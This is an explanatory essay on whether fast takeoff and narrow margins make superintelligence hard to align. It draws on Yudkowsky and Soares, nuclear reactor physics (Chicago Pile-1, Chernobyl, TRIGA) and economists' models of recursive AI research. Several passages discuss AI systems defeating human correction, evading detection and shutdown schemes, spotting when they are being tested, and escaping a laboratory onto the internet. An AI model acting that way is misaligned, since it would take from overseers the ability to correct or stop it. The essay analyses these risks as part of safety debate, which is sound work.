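# Whether fast takeoff and narrow margins make superintelligence hard to align

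## The argument and its terms

Some AI researchers argue that a machine far more capable than any person would be hard to control even if its developers were careful, because of the structure of the problem. The machine's abilities could rise quickly. The gap between a system too weak to be useful and one strong enough to do great harm might be small. If AI systems help to build their successors, those successors may work differently inside from anything the developers tested. Once a system can resist correction, a mistake in it may be permanent. The best-known recent statement of this case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the subject for two decades. They compare controlling such a machine to running a nuclear reactor.

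### Four terms

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Steven Adler, who formerly worked at OpenAI, quotes the passage in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same passage describes a machine "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a higher standard, since a machine could outdo each person individually and still lose to all of them working together. The argument depends on when a system becomes able to defeat human attempts to correct it, and that point need not match either standard. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would already win, since it could copy itself at will and work around the clock.

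Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations they did not train it on, which is the difficult part. MIRI's introductory essay, *The Problem*, divides the work into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more basic difficulty, because developers train on behavior they can observe and have no method for checking what goal the system is pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares set a fairly modest standard of success in *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, where they define the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe.

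Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level capability to far beyond it. *AI takeoff*, an online encyclopedia entry, defines a "hard" takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months. Speed is separate from smoothness, and the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a sudden jump from fast but continuous growth. A bacterial colony that doubles every hour grows smoothly, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that it stays invisible for a day or two and then covers the dish within hours.

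Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. It is enough for one model to write the training code for the next, without any program rewriting itself.

### The premises

Yudkowsky and Soares present their case as a series of "curses" on engineering projects. Set out as premises, it runs as follows.

1. AI capability may rise from roughly human level to far beyond it faster than people can notice and respond.
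2. The window may be narrow. The window is the range of capability in which a system is useful enough for a stated purpose and not yet able to cause irreversible harm.
3. The process feeds itself, because more capable AI systems do more of the work that produces the next ones.
4. Running at high capability brings complications, meaning internal changes or interactions that tests at low capability did not show.
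5. Past a certain level of capability a system can defeat human correction, and nobody can undo a failure after that.

The conclusion is the first-try requirement: alignment must work the first time a system is able to defeat human correction.

The requirement to succeed on the first try follows almost by definition from premise 5, whatever the pace of progress, because a permanent failure rules out a second try. But premise 5 doesn't imply that the first try will fail. A railway bridge has to hold the first time a loaded train crosses it, and bridges usually do, because engineers can load the girders beforehand and know that a girder over a gorge behaves much like one in a yard. The reasons for pessimism therefore have to come from the other premises.

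Yudkowsky and Soares express the requirement as a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI cannot kill everyone or prevent its developers from changing its goals, and after it, the AI can do both. Developers can run tests only before the gap, but what they learn has to hold after it. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, they argue that this difference directly affects behavior, because only the later system correctly sees itself as having a realistic option of taking over. They compare this to a proposal to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. Making him the mock dictator of a town first is a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up.

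One could fake the opportunity and see what the AI does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this trains only systems that are not smart enough to see through the test, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. One could instead read the system's internal states and predict what it would do with real power, but they reply that this prediction depends on a theory of machine cognition that nobody has tested across the gap. Having several superintelligences police one another meets the same objection, because the policing scheme also gets only one trial under real conditions. Adler extends the point to early shutdown. If developers plan to detect a misaligned system and switch it off before it can escape, their detection scheme must work on the first try.

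This style of reply is strong against the claim that a safeguard removes the requirement, but weaker against the more modest claim that safeguards improve the odds. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. That figure is optimistic, because a system looking for a way past both would tend to make their failures less independent, but the example shows that "one try" and "poor odds" are separate claims. Adler says he is torn. He feels it should be possible to add some robustness this way, but he would not want to bet on it at such stakes.

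Premise 4 turns a demanding requirement into a probable failure. If systems after the gap resembled systems before it in the respects that matter, earlier tests would carry over, as they do for the bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares use Newtonian mechanics to illustrate how this can fail. The theory made excellent predictions for two centuries, and the signs that it would fail at very high speeds were a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. They imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy it if it botches the job. Scientists relying on Newton's laws would have had overwhelming evidence that they were ready, and they would have been wrong. The example shows that a well-confirmed theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens, and plenty of theories have held up in new conditions.

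The first three premises concern time and room to recover. Under premise 1, developers have less time to notice that an old test result no longer holds. Researchers outside MIRI worry about this too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a pace of change that human institutions were not designed for and that by default leaves no time for slow trial and error. Under premise 2, developers overshoot the narrow window in which a system is useful and still correctable. If the window were wide, they could stop there and perhaps use the system for years to study alignment.

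Premise 3 gives a mechanism for premise 1. MIRI notes that developers can redesign digital systems quickly, even after deployment, so each improvement can speed up the next. Premise 3 also supports premise 4, because successors designed by AI systems are likely to differ internally from the ones people studied. Feedback loops are also a common cause of thresholds, where a little more of the same ingredient produces a very different result. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site cites the human brain as possible evidence of a threshold in intelligence, since it is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, with no special module for engineering. The comparison is loose, because language and science may have been what set humans apart, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. They also hold that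 their wider case would still hold if takeoff were slow.

### Where the argument comes from

The statistician I. J. Good stated the core of premise 3 in a paper usually dated 1965. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is a brief statement of the alignment problem. Good gives no rate in this passage, so a machine that took thirty years to design a better one would still satisfy every step of his argument.

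In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. MIRI later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He said Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers were unusually good at improving one another, assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

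Yudkowsky replied that the important variable was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The distinction is fair, because Engelbart's tools helped people think but did not change the people using them. The debate did not settle whether AI research depends on a few deep insights or, as Hanson argued, on thousands of small ones.

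In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom framed the question more formally. He treated the rate of improvement as the effort applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to being improved, and considered what would follow if one project pulled far ahead of the rest. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide, Hanson reviewed the book and again doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. A reader commenting on the guide thought Bostrom's case for faster over slower takeoffs was weak. The chapter's main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were stocks of computing power and written material that a new system could suddenly exploit, and the reader thought these were one-off gains that developers had probably already used up.

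By the time of their tenth chapter, "A Cursed Problem", Yudkowsky and Soares had shifted their emphasis from the speed of the intelligence explosion to the gap between before and after. Readers still tend to mistake the claim about the gap for one about speed. In a discussion beneath *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant complains of this and argues, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

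### What the chapter borrows from engineering

The chapter takes most of its structure from nuclear reactors, in which the process can run faster than its operators, the margin between working and exploding is thin, the reaction amplifies itself, and some effects appear only at high power. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the book's site, puts the margin at about 0.65 percent. Enrico Fermi's team built that first reactor in 1942 under the stands of a Chicago rackets court, with few of the precautions a modern inspector would demand. The lesson the authors draw is that it didn't melt down because Fermi had worked out beforehand how it would behave, and they argue that no one understands AI even a fraction as well.

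The chapter draws one comparison from space probes, which meet their real operating conditions only when no engineer can reach them. It draws another from computer security, where an opponent searches for the one unusual input that breaks a system, so the defense has to hold even there. Neither comparison fully captures premise 5. As Adler observes, a space agency that loses a lander can try again after a few years' work, at a cost of some hundreds of millions of dollars.

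### What the argument does not claim

Adler reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity could solve alignment with enough trial and error, as it solved flight, and that they would like people to build superintelligence eventually. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the book's site, they allow that alignment need not be perfect, since a designer who understood the system well could in principle build in some tolerance for error. They object to attempting alignment with present methods, which grow systems whose workings nobody can read.

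They also set no date. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, on the same site, they say the dangerous point could be six months away, or the field could stall for six years before an insight that then takes another six years to mature. In the book, they distinguish "hard calls", such as when superintelligence will arrive and by what technical route, from "easy calls" about where things end up, much as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of water without tracking the molecules. MIRI is more specific about timing in its essay, where it says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades off.

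The five premises alone do not establish the claim in the book's title. According to Adler, that claim also requires that the system end up with goals its developers did not intend, that those goals be best served without people, and that the system be capable of killing everyone. Adler notes that the journalist Timothy B. Lee fully expects an AI system to escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage, but doubts that it could cause extinction. Someone with that view can accept much of premises 1 to 4 and still think people would get a second try.

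### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 can be tested with fairly ordinary evidence, namely how often past technologies improved suddenly and how fast measured AI capability is rising now. Expert forecasts are also relevant, though they partly restate the same data. Testing premise 2 requires first deciding what a system is supposed to be useful for, then finding evidence on whether the abilities that make it useful arrive together with the ones that make it dangerous. Premise 3 depends mainly on how much further progress each round of AI research produces, which economists' growth models can turn into a speed. For the first four premises, reactors show only that one technology can combine these features, which is little evidence about whether AI does.

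Premise 4 is partly testable. Researchers can retrain a model and look for changes in behavior that earlier tests missed, and theorists can ask whether a system that modifies itself would have reason to keep its goals. Direct evidence for premise 5 would be the catastrophe itself. The closest substitute is the record of incidents in which AI agents got past their developers' controls, and people have so far regained control after each one.

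## What nuclear reactors show about speed and narrow margins

Engineers can calculate how quickly a nuclear reactor's power will rise and how close the reactor is to a runaway chain reaction, so reactors are a good case for checking what "fast" and "narrow" mean in the argument. Their history includes a team that stayed inside a very thin margin and one that lost control.

### How a chain reaction grows

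When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, or fission. This releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of those split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed without causing fission. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes.

If k is below 1, the reaction fades unless a source keeps adding neutrons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) works through an example with k at 0.6 and a source that adds 100 neutrons per generation. The total rises to 160, then 196, and eventually settles at 250. The settled level is the source multiplied by 1/(1 − k), so at a k of 0.986 the multiplier is about 71. As k approaches 1 from below, the reactor responds more strongly to small changes, but it still levels off. At exactly 1 the reaction sustains itself at constant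 power, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

A neutron typically takes only about a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, though the figure varies with the reactor's design. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for Canadian reactors, uses a thousandth of a second, while an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) implies about 0.00006 seconds. At a ten-thousandth of a second, a k of only 1.001 would multiply the power by e (about 2.72) every tenth of a second and by more than 20,000 in one second, which is too fast for any operator to control.

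Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons are released late. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out at the moment of fission. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come out only when fragments of the split nucleus decay. The average delay for uranium-235 is 12.5 seconds, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993). Delayed neutrons make up 0.65 percent of the total.

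Suppose 1,000 neutrons are present and k is 1.001. The next generation will number 1,001, but about 6.5 of them will be late. Until they arrive there are only about 994.5, fewer than before, so the late neutrons limit how fast the reaction can grow. Now suppose k is 1.0075. The next generation will number 1,007.5, and about 1,001 of those are prompt neutrons, which appear almost at once, so the reaction can grow without the late ones. Once k reaches about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and engineers call the reactor prompt critical.

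### The arithmetic of the margin

Let ρ be the amount by which k exceeds 1. (Strictly it is that amount divided by k, which makes almost no difference at this size.) Below the prompt threshold, the time T in which power multiplies by e is roughly

T = ℓ/ρ + (β − ρ)/(λρ)

where ℓ is the prompt neutrons' lifetime of 0.0001 seconds and β is the delayed share of 0.0065. The remaining constant, λ, is the fraction of the waiting delayed-neutron sources that decay each second. It is about 0.08, the inverse of 12.5 seconds.

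For an excess of 0.001, the prompt term is 0.1 seconds and the delayed term is 0.0055 divided by 0.00008, or 68.75 seconds, so power takes about 69 seconds to multiply by e. The U.S. Department of Energy gives a λ of 0.1 for periods when power is rising, because short-lived sources then make up more of the total. That shortens the time to about 55 seconds, which still gives an operator nearly a minute to move a control rod.

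Once the excess is well past 0.0065, the delayed neutrons hardly matter, and T is close to ℓ/(ρ − β). An excess of 0.0075 gives 0.0001 divided by 0.001, or about 0.1 seconds. Adding 0.65 percent to k has made the reactor's power grow nearly 700 times faster, because the reaction no longer has to wait for the delayed neutrons.

The values in between, with all the delayed neutrons treated as a single group, are as follows.

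| k | Time for power to multiply by e | Growth in one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 123 seconds | 0.8 percent |
| 1.001 | 69 seconds | 1.5 percent |
| 1.003 | 15 seconds | 7 percent |
| 1.006 | 1.2 seconds | a little over 2 times |
| 1.0075 | 0.1 seconds | more than 20,000 times |

According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the growth time changes smoothly through 1.0065, which is a convenient marker for where the slow timescale gives way to the fast one. The department also warns that a reactor even approaching prompt critical is likely to suffer damage, because its power can rise by several thousand percent in under a second.

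The margin can shrink even if nobody changes the reactor's design. The delayed share for plutonium-239 is 0.0020, less than a third of the figure for uranium-235. An ordinary power reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs, so its average delayed share can drop from 0.0070 to 0.0055, which leaves its operators with about a fifth less margin.

### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's team at Chicago found the threshold by taking measurements as they approached it. Every night during construction they left indium foil near the center of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. That reading grows without limit as k approaches 1, which makes it hard to extrapolate, so they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading to get a number that would fall to zero at the critical point. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain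 Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the results: 390 at the fifteenth layer of bricks, 149 at the thirty-sixth, 25 at the fifty-first and 9.5 at the fifty-fourth. The curve reached zero at about the fifty-sixth layer, and the team stopped at the fifty-seventh.

They needed these readings because their advance estimates were off. They had planned to build a roughly complete sphere. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimates. Fermi concluded that earlier experiments had put the multiplication factors of the uranium and graphite lattices about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. That error is roughly half the margin between critical and prompt critical.

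Fermi's figures allow a rough estimate of what the original plan would have produced. The pile became critical at an effective radius of 355 centimeters, which implies that an infinitely large pile of the same materials, with no surface leakage, would have had a k of about 1.054. Leakage is inversely proportional to the square of the radius, so a full sphere with the pile's maximum radius of 388 centimeters would have had a k of about 1.008 without absorbers, which is past the prompt threshold. The team would presumably have noticed long before then, since they inserted neutron-absorbing cadmium strips and removed them once a day to check. But the calculation suggests that theory alone would not have been precise enough.

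*The First Reactor* draws on interviews with more than a dozen witnesses to describe the experiment on December 2, 1942. Fermi's team withdrew the last control rod in stages. At each stage the neutron count rose and leveled off, as it should with k below 1. Fermi correctly predicted each movement of the instruments, according to *Assembly for the Test*. Before the final withdrawal he announced that this time the reading would keep climbing, and it did.

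The factor was 1.0006, so the team had used less than a tenth of the margin. The formula above gives 123 seconds for power to multiply by e, close to the "relaxation time" of about two minutes that Fermi reported. Accounts differ on how fast the reaction grew and how long it ran. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, say it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which would be a rise of about 16,000 times. Fermi reported that it doubled roughly every minute with the cadmium fully out. The slower figure may have arisen because the Smyth Report defines relaxation time as the time to double, while physicists usually mean the time to multiply by e. *The Curve is Exponential* also gives 28 minutes of operation, but in an account published by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi ordered the shutdown less than five minutes after he announced that the pile was critical.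 In every version, the operators had plenty of time to act.

The pile was easy to control. Fermi found that with one of the control strips a centimeter from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. To hold the pile steady, an operator only had to move the strip a centimeter or two every so often, mainly to compensate for changes in air pressure.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Fermi's understanding for the safe outcome. The pile had no containment building, but it did have two safety rods that weights would pull in automatically if the neutron level rose past a set limit, and any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction by itself. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* describes another emergency rod tied to the balcony rail, where the physicist Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut the rope with an axe. According to Fermi's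 report, the automatic safety device ended the first run, at about half a watt. The team understood the reaction well enough to know what to measure and what kind of shutdown would work, and they relied on both the measurements and the shutdown devices.

The Chicago pile is weaker evidence about complications. Ten days later the team ran it at about 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation in and around the building. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that running at such low power avoided many of the problems of commercial reactors. They write that if an unknown effect had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could respond, Chicago would have an exclusion zone today.

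### Chernobyl

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986, during a test of its turbine generator. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), a 1992 report by the IAEA's safety advisory group, revised an earlier account that had relied on Soviet officials and mostly blamed the operators. The new report gave more weight to the reactor's design, particularly three effects that made the reactor hard to control.

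Xenon-135 is a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly. About 95 percent of it forms from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of about six and a half hours. In a running reactor, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. If operators cut the power by half, neutrons immediately start destroying less xenon, but the iodine already in the fuel keeps decaying into more of it. The U.S. Department of Energy says the xenon then builds up for another seven or eight hours. Chernobyl's Unit 4 had run at half power for about eleven hours when its power fell to 30 megawatts of heat, for reasons that investigators could not establish. The operators could not raise it to the 700 megawatts planned for the test and went ahead at 200. As the xenon absorbed more neutrons, they compensated by withdrawing almost all the control rods.

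Steam made the situation worse. In most water-cooled reactors, water helps the reaction by slowing the neutrons down, so steam bubbles weaken it. The Chernobyl design used graphite to slow the neutrons, and the water mostly absorbed them. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons and k rose. The IAEA group reported that in a core with a normal mix of used fuel, losing all the water would raise k by four to five times the delayed share, more than enough to reach prompt critical. With fresh fuel, losing the water lowered k, because the first core included extra absorbers. The designers allowed operators to remove these absorbers as the fuel burned, but the design documents still described steam as lowering k.

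The control rods also had a flaw. Each had a length of graphite attached below its absorbing section, with water above and below the graphite when the rod was fully withdrawn. As a rod started down, its graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. The water had been absorbing neutrons, so losing it briefly raised k in the lower part of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction at first, and the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

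During the test, four of the eight cooling pumps slowed down as the turbine did. Less water flowed, more steam formed and k rose. Then the emergency rods went in, almost all of them from the top. By then the upper and lower halves of the core were behaving nearly as separate reactors, so a rise in the lower half was enough to do damage. The IAEA group thought the rods were probably decisive, but said nobody knows for certain what started the surge. A contributor to Nuclear Engineering International rejected the group's claim that heavy coolant flow had caused water to start boiling at the very bottom of the core. *CANDU Fundamentals* attributes the explosion to the same kind of rapid rise in power that occurs in a prompt-critical reactor.

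The operators had very little to help them control growth on that scale. The computer that calculated how much control remained took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle, and its display was about 50 meters from the control desk. At low power, operators might make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, guided mostly by experience.

Chernobyl supports part of premise 4, the one about complications. Anyone who tested the steam effect on a fresh core would have found that steam slowed the reaction, but later it sped the reaction up. Even then, the reactor's overall fast response to a rise in power was still negative in normal operation. It turned positive in the unusual state in which the accident happened, at 200 megawatts, far below normal power, with very few rods in the core. Chernobyl therefore shows that a system can behave differently outside the conditions in which people tested it. An AI system could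 leave those conditions by becoming more capable, but also in other ways.

Engineers also knew about the rod flaw. They had found it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the reactor's chief design engineer told the other plants and said he would correct it, but he never did. According to the IAEA group, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which it mattered would never occur. The operators did not know that keeping some rods in the core limited the steam effect. Yudkowsky and Soares stress how much Fermi understood. Before Chernobyl, some people also understood a critical danger, but their knowledge did not lead to a repair or reach the control room. This history makes complications look less mysterious than premise 4 suggests, but it adds a separate reason for pessimism, because a safe outcome needs good institutions as well as good theory.

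The explosion killed two workers that night, and 28 more people died of acute radiation syndrome within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. Engineers then modified the other reactors of the same type with more fixed absorbers, different fuel and faster emergency rods. If alignment has to work on the first try, nobody could make changes like these after a superintelligence escaped control.

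Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, is a better example of a complication that actually surprised the experts. It produced three times the energy its designers expected. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site recounts that the designers expected only the lithium-6 in the fuel to react, but the lithium-7 reacted too.

### Reactors that cross the line on purpose

Operators take TRIGA research reactors past prompt critical to produce short, intense pulses. The IAEA gives an example with an excess of 0.012, about 1.7 times the delayed share for that reactor. In practice the reactor shuts itself down, but if every neutron were prompt and nothing slowed the reaction, power would rise by a factor of 485 million in a tenth of a second and more than 10^86 in a full second.

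It does so because the fuel heats up. In many reactors, hot fuel absorbs more neutrons without fissioning, because its nuclei vibrate faster and can capture neutrons over a wider range of energies. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that this works immediately because the heat appears in the fuel, whereas the surrounding water takes seconds to warm up. TRIGA fuel responds especially strongly to heat. In the IAEA's example, the delayed share is about 0.007, so once heating has removed 0.005 from the excess, the reactor is back at the prompt threshold. Further heating takes it below the threshold, and the pulse dies away.

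Damping of this kind depends on design. Engineers normally build water-cooled reactors with slightly less water than would slow the neutrons best, so the reaction weakens when the water heats up and expands. With too much water, the same expansion would strengthen the reaction, and a rise in power would feed on itself. On their site, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a reactor taken 0.65 percent too far explodes, but this is true only if nothing damps the reaction quickly enough. A TRIGA reactor can enter the fast regime without damage, whereas the Chernobyl reactor exploded when it did.

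### How far the comparison carries

The reactor cases show that a process can amplify itself, change from slow to violent growth within a margin of one percent, and contain a safety system that makes an emergency worse. It is therefore wrong to reject the argument about AI on the grounds that technology never behaves this way. The Chicago reactor also shows that people can work safely near such a margin when they have a tested theory and an instrument that measures how close they are.

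Reactor cases can't show that AI has a comparable threshold, or that nothing would slow it down after it crossed one. The 0.65 percent figure comes from measurements of how uranium nuclei break apart. Nobody has derived an equivalent for machine intelligence, and it can't be inferred from the uranium figure.

The reactor comparison also lends more support to the worry that developers could lose control of the rate of improvement than to the claim that useful and dangerous systems lie close together. The 0.65 percent that Yudkowsky and Soares describe as the difference between a reactor with industrially useful power and one that explodes is a margin in k, which determines how fast power changes. A reactor's usefulness depends on the power itself, and an operator can hold k at 1 and run a suitable reactor steadily at a watt or at a billion watts. Premise 2 concerns a narrow range of capability,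 and capability is more like power than like k.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about thresholds by arguing that ignorance should make people more cautious. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, they say that AI developers are "flying blind", with no idea where any threshold lies or how close they are to it. They illustrate this with an imaginary argument about warm uranium bricks in a world without Fermi. One character is reassured that scientists cannot agree where the danger starts. The other answers that this disagreement shows the scientists don't understand the bricks well enough to keep stacking them. He also rejects the idea that every such process must safely reach a limit, since a bullet's speed has a limit and the bullet still goes through skin.

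This is a good answer to someone who accepts that there is a threshold and is reassured because nobody can locate it. It's a weaker answer to someone who doubts that there is one, because the reader of the imaginary argument already knows that uranium can run away, while whether AI can is the point in dispute. Given the same ignorance, AI progress might be strongly damped, like a TRIGA reactor, or the threshold might be far beyond anything developers will soon build. Still, even a person who gives a dangerous threshold one chance in ten, and who thinks that crossing it couldn't be undone, has good reason to want something like Fermi's foil readings before going further.

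The AI company Mechanize makes a broader objection in an essay that S.K. reposted with comments. It accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of offering analogies instead of evidence and doubts that there will be a sharp line between controllable and uncontrollable AI. Mechanize argues that most technologies develop gradually and that AI systems will probably go through a period when, like Microsoft, they can resist control in some situations but not others. It says developers could find and correct problems during that period.

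Reactors give some support to both sides. Gradual change is no protection in itself, because k can rise smoothly while the growth time falls from minutes to a tenth of a second. But the middle range is also where Fermi's team collected the readings they used to decide when to stop. Tests on intermediate AI systems would need to be as informative as those readings. S.K. suggests that they might not be, because AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them. The reactor is an easier case in this respect than the one Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about, because neutrons do not behave differently when a physicist measures them with indium foil, and they do not look for ways around a control rod.

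Delayed neutrons may be the part of the reactor comparison that applies best to AI. They make up less than one percent of the neutrons released, but they set the pace of the chain reaction as long as it needs them to sustain itself. AI research has slow steps too, such as building chips, running long experiments and waiting for people to review results. As long as each round of improvement depends on those steps, they limit how much faster work elsewhere can speed it up. This would change if AI systems could keep improving their successors without waiting for them, and if each round produced enough progress to sustain the next. The second condition is AI research's closest equivalent to a reactor's multiplication factor, and economists have tried to estimate it.

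## Growth models of AI that improves AI

In Bostrom's ratio of effort to recalcitrance, effort depends on budgets and hiring while people do the improving. Once the system does much of the work itself, effort rises with every improvement, and progress accelerates only if effort rises faster than recalcitrance. Bostrom had no measurements of either quantity, but economists have since put numbers into a similar model, adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 account of how research produces growth.

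### When AI does the research

The model tracks software efficiency, which doubles when a better algorithm halves the computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, efficiency doubled between nine and ten times in seven years.

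Discoveries usually get harder as a field matures. The returns to research, r, measure this as the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency once requires developers to double cumulative research effort if r = 1, and to quadruple it if r = 0.5.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did. Dividing the growth in required effort by the growth in the workforce gives

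time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 0.8, the required effort grows by a factor of 2.38 while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before. At r = 2, the required effort grows by a factor of 1.41, so each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, the next nine take the following times.

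| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8T | 24.6T |
| 1 | 1 | T | 10T |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.35T | 6.3T |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.04T | 3.3T |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, about 9.2T at r = 1.2. Real software must reach some limit first, so the model stops applying before then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical runaway. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

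The table also shows that r alone does not determine speed. With r = 0.8 and a first doubling of one month, ten doublings take about two years. With r = 2 and a first doubling of one year, they take more than three. So even if research returns diminish too fast for a runaway, a thousandfold improvement could still arrive sooner than any institution could handle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a reason to expect a short T. Soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, developers could run many times more of them than there are leading human researchers today.

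Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* uses human population as an example of this feedback outside computing, with r above 1, so that each doubling took less time than the last. That acceleration ended in the twentieth century, when people began having smaller families. A feedback loop can therefore stay strong for centuries and then weaken because one part of it changes, which a model with a constant r cannot represent.

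### Estimates of r

The quickest way to estimate r is to compare the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, r is about 1.6. Among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in one study of frontier-scale training and by a factor of 10 in another that covers the whole development process. Staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year. Pairing the extremes gives values of r from 0.8 to 3.3, a range that covers every row of the table.

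Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows, measured by the number of human researchers, across several areas of machine learning and computer science. They found that software probably improves faster, which puts r, the ratio of the two rates, above 1. In that case, they argue, the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce much more advanced ones within months, on the same chips.

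Earlier estimates put much of the probability on r being above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think the data are weak and the models misspecified. Good records of software progress are rare. Computer chess is an exception, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, because the developers of the Stockfish chess engine left a detailed history of its improvement. But a chess engine is very narrow software, so its r may not be close to that of general AI.

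Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, built a forecast from such estimates by running a simulation many times with inputs drawn from ranges, including an r between 0.4 and 3.6. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period.

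The least well-supported input to their simulation is the estimate of how far efficiency can rise before it hits a limit. Davidson interviewed people about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then asked others to review the answers. In the discussion of the post, he agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would assign more probability to very dramatic outcomes.

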